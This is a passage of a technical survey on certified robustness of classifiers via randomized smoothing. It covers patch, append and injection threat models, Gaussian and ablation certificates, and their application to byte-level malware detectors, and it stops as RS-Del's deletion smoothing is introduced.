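# Certified robustness against patch and content-insertion attacks: randomized smoothing and its limits

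## Certificates, and two kinds of attack: overwriting a block and inserting content

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can change a classifier's answer on a given input. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into classes, such as a neural network that labels photographs or a detector that separates malicious files from harmless ones. Randomized smoothing yields such proofs for almost any classifier by running it on many randomly altered copies of the input and returning the most common answer. The best-known form of smoothing covers attackers who change an image slightly all over. Many attackers instead overwrite one block of the input with content of their choice, or leave the original alone and add content to it.

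### Why testing is not enough

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently around 2013. Biggio's group showed that a small malicious change at test time could make support vector machines and neural networks misclassify an input. Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the change could be too faint to see.

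Researchers then proposed defences, but better attacks defeated most of them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that the 2018 ICLR conference accepted nine papers on defences, and that attackers defeated six of them before the conference opened and another thirteen defences soon after. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing, so a defence can pass its tests and still be defeated later.

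### What a certificate is

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input and $\mathcal{N}(x)$ a set of inputs around $x$. A certificate is a guarantee that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x).$$

The threat model $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of everything the attacker is assumed to be able to turn $x$ into. It usually grows with a size $r$, such as the number of bytes the attacker may change, and the certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the guarantee holds on this input. The definition limits only the changes, so the certificate of Huang and colleagues holds even when the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model, the source of randomness and the certification scheme.

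A two-class linear classifier has the simplest certificate. The classifier returns the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, and the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the sign flips is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is 20 and the length of $w$ is 5, so no change to $x$ of length less than 4 can alter the answer. Deep networks have no such formula, so most research on certification develops other ways to obtain a guarantee.

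A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the classifier confidently mislabels $x$, the certificate guarantees the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify, but only for tiny radii.

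Defences are usually evaluated on three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for that size. Empirical robustness is accuracy against attacks that someone has run, and *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that it depends on a fixed set of attacks and gives no guarantee against others.

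*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) compares a certified classifier with the best practical defence of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The practical defence kept about 14% accuracy against a new attack with a square patch of 42 by 42 pixels, though a stronger attack could lower that figure. The certified classifier had 13.9% certified accuracy at the same size, which no such patch can lower because the proof covers them all. The certificate came with lower accuracy on clean images, about 44% against 71% for the practical defence.

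A model's true robustness, the share of images it labels correctly even under attack, lies between its certified and empirical figures. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. Certificates exist for 55 of those, and the best known attacks fool the model on 15 of the other 25. The remaining 10 are undecided, so true robustness is between 55% and 65%.

The lack of a certificate does not show that an attack exists. Most certification methods are conservative: they either confirm that no attack succeeds or give no certificate, and Cohen and colleagues note that they may give none even when the input is safe. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls a certified radius sound if no attack succeeds within it, and complete if some attack succeeds at any larger radius. A certificate must be sound but need not be complete. For common neural networks, exact certification, which is both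 sound and complete, is an NP-complete problem, and in practice the computation required grows very quickly with network size. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations.

### The threat models

Early work on certification mostly measured an attack by distance. The L2 ball of radius $r$ holds every $x'$ with

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le r,$$

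which is ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixel values. A fixed budget can go into a few large changes or many small ones. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues calculate, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

The L0 ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ contains every $x'$ of the same length that differs from $x$ in at most $\rho$ positions, by any amount. For sequences of bytes or words, the number of differing positions is the Hamming distance, and the set is also called the Hamming ball.

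A patch attack is narrower, since the changed positions must lie together. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the region with a grid $P$ that has ones over the patch and zeros elsewhere. If $J$ is the grid of all ones, $\odot$ multiplies position by position and $z$ is any image at all, the attacker can reach exactly the images

$$(J - P) \odot x + P \odot z,$$

for every allowed placement of $P$. Outside the patch nothing changes, and inside it everything may. For a file, write $x$ as three stretches $u\,b\,v$; the attacker replaces the middle one by any $b'$ of the same length. A square patch of side $m$ changes at most $m^2$ pixels, so it always lies in the L0 ball with $\rho = m^2$, as Levine and Feizi observe.

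None of these sets contains an input longer than $x$. To include longer inputs, Huang and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The edit-distance ball of radius $r$ contains every sequence within $r$ such edits of $x$.

Insertion attacks are special cases in which the new content is a single contiguous payload $q$ of at most $p$ elements. An append attack turns $x$ into $x\,q$. An injection attack splits $x$ into $u\,v$, with $v$ nonempty, and produces $u\,q\,v$, which shifts all of $v$ to later positions.

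### Why attackers work in blocks

An attacker in the physical world can't edit an image's pixels directly, but can put a sticker on a stop sign to try to make a car misread it. The sticker appears in the camera image as a visible patch that covers a limited area and can have any content. *LaVAN*, a patch attack that Levine and Feizi cite, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero with a 42-by-42 square on 299-by-299-pixel images, about 2% of the picture. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) applies the idea to the edges of traffic signs, using printed samples photographed from varying distances and angles.

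Attackers who modify program files favour blocks for a different reason. Almost any change to a program's working bytes risks breaking it, and malware that no longer runs is useless. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that attackers therefore put their payloads in particular places where they don't break the program.

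A Windows executable starts with headers, which hold what the operating system needs to load the program, and a section table, which records where each section is in the file. The sections come next and contain compiled code, data and resources. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which the loader ignores (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*).

The file also contains unused space. According to Microsoft, a section's initialized data must take up a multiple of a fixed unit on disk, and *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)* gives 512 bytes as the default unit. A section with 700 bytes of content therefore occupies 1,024 bytes and leaves 324 unused. Overwriting one of these gaps is a patch attack, and overwriting several is several patches at once. Adding bytes to the overlay is an append attack. Adding new sections, or extra room between existing parts, is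 an injection attack.

These payloads are usually thousands of bytes long, according to Gibert and colleagues. The attacks that Ponte and colleagues benchmark range from small header rewrites to megabytes of added material. Ponte and colleagues measure them all by edit distance because it covers both replacement and insertion on a single scale.

Threat models usually don't require the modified program to still run, so the edit-distance ball around a piece of malware includes many broken files that no attacker would send. Including them is safe, because a certificate for a set covers every subset of it. But the certificate must then hold for the broken files too, so the certified radius may be smaller.

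### One inserted byte, and one overwritten block

Inserting a single byte at the front of a 10,000-byte file produces a file at edit distance 1 from the original, because edit distance counts the insertion as one change.

Inserting one byte at the start of a 10,000-byte file shifts every original byte one position to the right. Hamming distance is defined only for sequences of equal length, so comparing the two files requires dropping the last byte of the new one. Two random bytes differ with probability 255/256, so in a file of random bytes about 9,960 of the 10,000 positions would differ. Real programs contain long runs of identical bytes, which still match after the shift, so fewer positions differ, though the count can easily reach the thousands. One inserted byte can therefore move a file outside any Hamming ball of reasonable size. The same shift is the main difficulty for detectors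 that split a file into fixed chunks and classify it by a vote over the chunks.

Overwriting 1,000 consecutive bytes of a 10,000-byte file leaves its length unchanged. The Hamming distance is at most 1,000, and less if some new bytes equal the old ones. The edit distance is also at most 1,000, since each substitution counts as one edit. If byte values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L2 distance can reach $\sqrt{1000}$, about 31.6. A ball of that radius also contains files in which all 10,000 bytes have changed by about 80 of their 255 levels, so an L2 certificate large enough to cover any such overwrite would also have to cover changes to the whole file. Byte values are also codes, so a small numerical change to an instruction byte can produce a different instruction.

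| Threat model | 1,000 bytes overwritten in place | 1,000 bytes appended | One byte inserted at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ball | only if the radius is large enough (up to 31.6) | no | no |
| L0 or Hamming ball, $\rho = 1{,}000$ | yes | no | no |
| One patch of up to 1,000 bytes | yes | no | no |
| Edit-distance ball, radius 1,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Append, payload up to 1,000 bytes | no | yes | no |
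| Injection, payload up to 1,000 bytes | no | no | yes |

The Hamming ball and the patch model both cover an overwritten block, but the Hamming ball is far larger. In a 10,000-byte file, a block of 1,000 bytes has 9,001 possible positions. The number of ways to choose any 1,000 bytes has more than 1,400 digits. A proof that uses only the Hamming ball has to hold for all of those choices, while a proof built for patches can rely on the changed bytes being contiguous.

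A classifier in use may receive an input that has already been attacked. Patch attacks and edits are reversible, meaning that if $x'$ is a patched version of $x$, then $x$ is a patched version of $x'$. A certificate issued for the received file or image therefore also covers the original, and the classifier must give both the same answer. Insertion is not reversible, because removing a payload is a deletion, so a certificate against added content alone does not cover the shorter original. Even for patches, reversibility helps only if the method can certify an attacked image. Zhou and colleagues prove that one popular family of methods, which masks parts of the image, never can when the attack has fooled the underlying model.

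### Probabilistic and deterministic certificates

A certificate has to come from an argument about the classifier, because checking every attack in the threat model is infeasible. Huang and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than $10^{308}$ runs of the model for an edit distance of 128 bytes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) divides the field into deterministic methods, which compute outer bounds on the network's behaviour, and probabilistic methods based on randomized smoothing.

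Smoothing usually has too many possible copies to count every vote, so the certifier estimates the vote from a random sample, with a margin for sampling error. For example, Levine and Feizi describe a defence for small images of handwritten digits that shows the model only 45 of the 784 pixels at a time, and there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose the 45. The resulting certificate may be wrong with a small probability $\alpha$, which the user picks in advance. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a run over 10,000 inputs would issue at most about ten false certificates on average. This probability comes from the certifier's random sampling and is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. If the certificate is true, no attack in the threat model succeeds. If the sampled vote is too close, the certifier abstains, which is another reason a safe input may not get a certificate.

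A deterministic certificate has no sampling error. One way to get one is to limit the number of copies so that the model can classify them all. If each copy shows the model only one band of adjacent pixel columns, an image 28 pixels wide has only 28 copies, and the votes can be counted exactly. Levine and Feizi's 13.9% on ImageNet is a deterministic figure. Rounding can still cause errors, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* warns that the radius a program computes may be unsound even when the formula behind it is sound. Comparing whole numbers of votes is much less vulnerable to rounding errors than computing a radius from estimated probabilities.

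## Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

Gaussian smoothing makes each copy by adding fresh random noise to every pixel, and it certifies robustness to attacks measured by L2 distance. If one answer wins the vote by a wide margin, a short calculation gives a radius within which no attack can change the winner.

### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be the base classifier, the ordinary network that votes on the copies. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

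$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The notation $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ means that each pixel value receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ is heavy noise. The most common answer is $A$, with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up is $B$, with probability $p_B$.

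### From the vote to a radius

When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the noisy copies on which the network votes come from $Y = x + \delta + \varepsilon$ instead of $X = x + \varepsilon$. The two distributions have the same shape and their centres are $\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart, so they largely overlap if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is small compared with $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert = 0.25$, they share about 80% of their probability. The probability of any event, including the network answering $A$, can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points between them. If $A$ had 90% of the vote before the attack, it still has at least 70% after it.

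The exact worst case is a little better than that. The certificate uses only the fact that $f$ answers $A$ on a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, so it must hold for every classifier with that property. The worst such classifier answers $A$ on a region that holds $p_A$ of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. Adding points in increasing order of their density under $Y$ relative to $X$, until the region holds $p_A$ of the first cloud, produces this region. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, no other region with the same share of the first cloud holds less of the second.

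For two Gaussian clouds the ratio of the densities is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal draw is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. The boundary that leaves $p_A$ of the first cloud on the $A$ side leaves this share of the second cloud there:

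$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example above this comes to 78%. The same argument from the other side bounds the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. Class $A$ keeps its lead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of $B$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, that condition is $\lVert\delta\rVert < R$ with

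$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

A certifier with a bound only on the top class can assume that all remaining votes go to one other class, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The radius then simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the full formula gives 0.73 and the simplified formula gives 0.64.

We can check the formula on the linear classifier from the previous section, where the input was at distance 4 from the decision boundary. Noise pushes a copy across the boundary only if the noise's component in the direction of $w$ exceeds 4, so $p_A = \Phi(4/\sigma)$ and the formula gives $R = 4$ for any $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves every two-class linear classifier unchanged and certifies its exact radius.

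The same reasoning works for other kinds of noise, but the ratio is harder to work with for words or bytes. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that for discrete inputs, many points can share the same ratio. The worst classifier may then have to answer $A$ on only a fraction of the tied points, and the formula with $\Phi$ no longer applies.

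### Why the network can stay a black box

The derivation uses only how often $f$ gives each answer on noisy copies of $x$. It does not depend on the layers, the weights or the training, and $f$ may itself be random. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with methods that propagate bounds through a network layer by layer. Those methods restrict the architecture and need special training, while smoothing changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last.

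The number of pixels does not appear in the formula either. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise vector has a length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that smoothing can certify there. But the noise is spread over 150,528 dimensions, and only its component along $\delta$ affects how much the noise distributions around the original and perturbed images overlap. That component has standard deviation $\sigma$ in any number of dimensions.

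Cohen and colleagues prove that no method using only the votes can certify a radius larger than $R$, because for any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, some base classifier produces the same votes at $x$ but a different winner at $x + \delta$. A real network may be far more robust than its certificate. In their extreme example, the smoothed version of a one-dimensional classifier gives the same answer everywhere, but its certified radius at one point can be arbitrarily close to zero.

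Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence and trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. They derived their bound from differential privacy, a theory of data protection in which random noise keeps a computation's output nearly as likely after a small change to its input. Li and colleagues improved the bound with a tool from information theory, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the tight bound. When the top class has 99% of the vote and the runner-up 1%, the differential-privacy formula certifies a radius of about $0.55\sigma$ and the tight formula $2.33\sigma$.

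### Estimating the vote

To estimate $p_A$ from a random sample of copies, Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most common answer as the candidate $A$.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set, 100,000 copies, and count how many receive the answer $A$.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that is too high with probability at most $\alpha$.
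4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 1/2, return $A$ with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because the most frequent class in a sample may have come first partly by luck, so its count in that sample tends to overstate its true probability. If the small sample picks the wrong class, the lower bound computed from the large sample will usually be under 1/2, and the procedure abstains.

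The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a count of $k$ votes out of $n$, it is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$. If all $n$ copies agree, that condition is $p^n = \alpha$, so $\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ the bound is 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, even for a network that gives the same answer to every possible image, and a single overwritten block can easily be longer than that. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly:

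| Noisy copies, all in agreement ($\alpha = 0.001$) | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | $4.35\sigma$ |

Sampling error reduces the certified radius much less when the vote is not close to unanimous. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, the exact formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$. Estimating the vote from 100,000 copies gives $1.26\sigma$, and using 1,000 copies gives about $1.1\sigma$. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) develops approximations for predicting how much the radius shrinks with a smaller sample.

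*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a deterministic method, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies. For a unanimous vote, however, cutting the error probability $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. With 100,000 copies, the same cut lowers the largest certifiable radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy changes little with $\alpha$. The error probability never reaches zero, though, and even rare errors add up over many decisions.

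Small changes to how votes are counted can break the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) identifies such a fault in AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards low-confidence votes. Its image certificate uses the share of $A$ among the remaining votes, but the Gaussian proof needs the probability that a copy both survives the filter and is classified as $A$. Suppose 19% of all copies survive and are classified as $A$, and 1% survive and are classified as $B$. The share of $A$ among survivors is 95%, which would give a radius of $1.64\sigma$. The correct probabilities, 0.19 and 0.01, give only $0.72\sigma$.

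A user who wants the smoothed prediction without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 per ImageNet image, which took 0.15 seconds, and abstained on 12% of images because the top class's lead was too small. With 10,000 copies, they abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$, which cannot change the true winner but may bring the vote so close to even that the sampling procedure abstains most of the time.

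### The trade between noise, accuracy and radius

For a given vote the radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so more noise looks like a free gain. The difficulty is that the network has to recognize the noisy copies, and heavier noise destroys more of the image. The 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 networks trained on noisy images, give the trade in percentages of a 500-image test set:

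| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 1.0$ | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros appear because sampling limits the certified radius to 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. Beyond that radius, certified accuracy drops straight to zero, however good the network is.

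Current figures are higher, though the gain depends on the network. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran standard smoothing at $\sigma = 0.5$ on 2,048 ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 trained with the 2019 method had 60.0% clean accuracy and 47.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, close to the old result. A large vision transformer preceded by a denoising model had 59.4% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75. These are not the best figures that smoothing can reach at each radius, because they used one noise level for all radii.

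In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet. Deterministic methods now work at that scale too, using networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. Zargarbashi and colleagues list 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 for the largest LipNeXt model, against 56.1% for their smoothed ResNet-50. The LipNeXt certificate takes one run of the network and has no sampling error, while the smoothed one takes 2,000 runs.

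Larger images tolerate more noise. If a network averages each block of two by two pixels, the noise halves, so $\sigma$ can double, which doubles the certified radius. But doubling the resolution also doubles the L2 norm of a change that covers a fixed share of the picture, so the larger radius helps only against changes to a fixed number of pixels.

The best noise level also differs from image to image. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate, because the proof compares two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and an attacker might shift the input to a point where the system picks a different one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. They treat the choice of $\sigma$ as a classification task, smooth and certify that classifier too, and report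 the smaller of its radius and the image classifier's. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Inference required about 60% more computation.

### Networks that can read noisy images

The theorem holds for any network, but a network trained without noise usually classifies the noisy copies poorly and gets no useful certificate. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, confirm that certified accuracy falls sharply without noise in training, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. Training on noisy images solves this, but it takes longer and lowers clean accuracy somewhat. It also means that a network already trained without noise usually has to be retrained before it can be usefully certified.

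Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier by using a separate model to clean each noisy copy first. The same proof applies because the cleaner and the classifier together form another base classifier. Carlini and colleagues later used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each copy in one step.

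The denoiser's errors grow with the noise level. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) expresses the denoised image as the original plus $\sigma$ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. In its test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the denoised copies and the originals rose steadily with $\sigma$. The paper proposes training the classifier on the noise samples whose denoised images it classifies worst. This improved certified accuracy on three benchmarks, including ImageNet, but made the method less convenient because the classifier again needs training.

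### What cheaper certification gives up

Certification is slow because each input needs its own large sample of noisy copies. In 2019, on one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours at that rate. The copies are independent, so more hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

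Some methods use fewer samples on easy inputs. In CIFAR-10 tests by Park and colleagues, two such methods ran the network about 5,900 and 7,300 times per image instead of 10,000. But the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a certifier who stops as soon as the count looks good needs a bound designed for repeated checks.

To avoid most of the network runs, Lin and colleagues approximate the network near $x$ by a linear function, derive from it an approximate distribution of the network's predictions under noise, and sample from that distribution instead. Certification ran up to 494 times faster on two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid. However, the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the approximate distribution, and the linear approximation assumes small noise. At $\sigma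 = 0.25$, the noise on an ImageNet image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 97. They also report strong certificates for networks not trained on noise, which do badly when smoothing uses their actual predictions on noisy inputs, as the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires.

Park and colleagues train a second network to predict $p_A$ from the clean image in a single run. Their certifier subtracts a fixed safety margin from the prediction, which they set by comparing predictions with sampled votes on held-out images. On four image sets, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies. The computation saved during certification offset the extra training after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

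This guarantee is weaker than that of standard smoothing, where the chance of a false certificate is at most $\alpha$ for every input. The margin of Park and colleagues guarantees only that the predicted bound is correct for a chosen share of inputs drawn from the same source as the held-out images. Their main comparison lets the bound fail with probability up to 25% for both their method and the smoothing baseline, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Park and colleagues also tested stricter settings, down to 1%.

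Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same kind of trade with a simpler method. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and use the results to set a threshold on the network's confidence in one noisy copy of an image. At test time, an input above the threshold counts as certified. This guarantees that, on average over future inputs, an attack both changes the answer and gets past the threshold at most 5% of the time. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so the rate among certified inputs can be higher.

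At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, the measured rate was 2.3%. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%, and the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which were used to choose the answer. The loss in accuracy grows quickly with the radius. At 0.5, certified accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for standard smoothing. When the system instead ran the full certificate on every input that the threshold rejected, it certified as many images as standard smoothing, but the average rose to 829 runs per image and the 5% allowance still applied.

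A guarantee on the average error over inputs does not bound the error for any particular input. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate can exceed 5% in rare classes or in parts of the data, and they assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive. An attacker who can choose the starting image, or the program to disguise, can look for the cases where the threshold is least reliable.

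## Smoothing by hiding or deleting parts of the input

Gaussian noise suits values that measure an amount, such as brightness, but adding 0.3 to a byte or a word does not produce a valid byte or word. For such data, smoothing instead hides most of the input from the base classifier. The certified radius is then the number of elements an attacker can change, to any values, without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction.

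### Showing the classifier a few random elements

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed this approach for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. In each copy of an image, they keep $k$ of the $d$ pixels, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a blank symbol.

Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ pixels. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the visible pixels, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every changed one. A random copy therefore shows at least one changed pixel with probability

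$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

A copy that shows no changed pixel is the same before and after the attack, so it gets the same answer. The attacker can influence only the other copies, and their share $\Delta$ is the vote budget of the attack. In the worst case all of them voted for the winning class $A$ and now vote for something else. If $A$ started with a share $p$, it keeps at least $p - \Delta$, which is still a majority if

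$$p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta.$$

If the runner-up's share is also known, the certificate can instead require the top class to lead by more than $2\Delta$, since each vote the attacker changes may go from the top class to the runner-up. Levine and Feizi use the majority condition in their experiments because the lead condition needs simultaneous bounds on every class, which adds sampling error when there are many classes.

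On handwritten digits, with 45 of 784 pixels visible, an attack on eight pixels has $\Delta = 0.378$, so the winner needs 87.8% of the vote. An attack on twelve pixels has $\Delta = 0.51$, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Showing fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the digits harder to recognize. The accuracies and median radii below are Levine and Feizi's, and the last column follows from the formula for $\Delta$:

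| Visible pixels (of 784) | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest radius possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 pixels | 21 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels | 5 |

On ImageNet, the best setting left 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible and reached 61% clean accuracy with a median certified radius of 16 pixels. An unprotected network of the same type can reach about 76% clean accuracy.

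These certificates probably understate the true robustness. On 275 of the digits, Levine and Feizi ran an attack that searches for a small set of pixels to change. The attack needed a median of 31 pixels to change the answer or make the classifier abstain, about four times the certified figure, though a better attack might need fewer.

The network must be able to recognize a blank pixel as blank. Levine and Feizi give every pixel a second channel that holds its inverse, so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a blank is (0, 0). In concurrent work, Lee and colleagues instead replaced hidden pixels with random values, so the network can't tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues' median radius was 4 pixels on the digits and 1 on ImageNet. For an ImageNet-sized input, Levine and Feizi calculate that a blanked copy contains more than twice as much information about the original as a randomized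 copy that keeps slightly more of the original values. The exact form of the blank matters much less. Filling hidden pixels with the average grey lowered accuracy on the digits by less than half a point and the radius by one pixel.

According to *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), Jia and colleagues later tightened the certificate by replacing the counting argument with an analysis based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Huang and colleagues calculate that this raises the bound on the vote by at most 0.001 for inputs of 1,000 elements or more. The 2024 paper proposes a different method, Box-NN, which gave better certificates than randomized ablation at most radii on two sets of small greyscale images but lost accuracy at small radii.

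### Blanking bytes in program files

Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, applied this kind of smoothing to malware detection. They make 100 copies of a file, blank each byte independently with probability 0.20, classify each copy with MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and take a vote. Accuracy on unattacked files was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for MalConv alone. They also tested an attack that opens gaps in a program and fills them with optimized bytes. On 100 malicious files modified by this attack, MalConv alone detected 14% and the smoothed version detected 81%.

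Gibert and colleagues give no certificate, and none is possible at their 20% blanking rate. If an attacker overwrites a single byte, it is visible in 80% of the copies. The vote budget is then 0.8, so the winner would need 130% of the vote to be certified. The probability that $r$ overwritten bytes are all hidden is $0.2^r$, and a certificate requires this probability to be at least one half. Certifying a few dozen bytes would require hiding about 99% of the file.

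Blanking more bytes would still not handle insertion. Blanking leaves the remaining bytes in their positions, so when one byte inserted at the front shifts the rest of the file, the original and the longer file have practically no blanked copies in common, and their votes can be unrelated.

### Deleting bytes instead

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, deletes each byte independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and joins the remaining bytes into a shorter sequence, which the base classifier takes as input.

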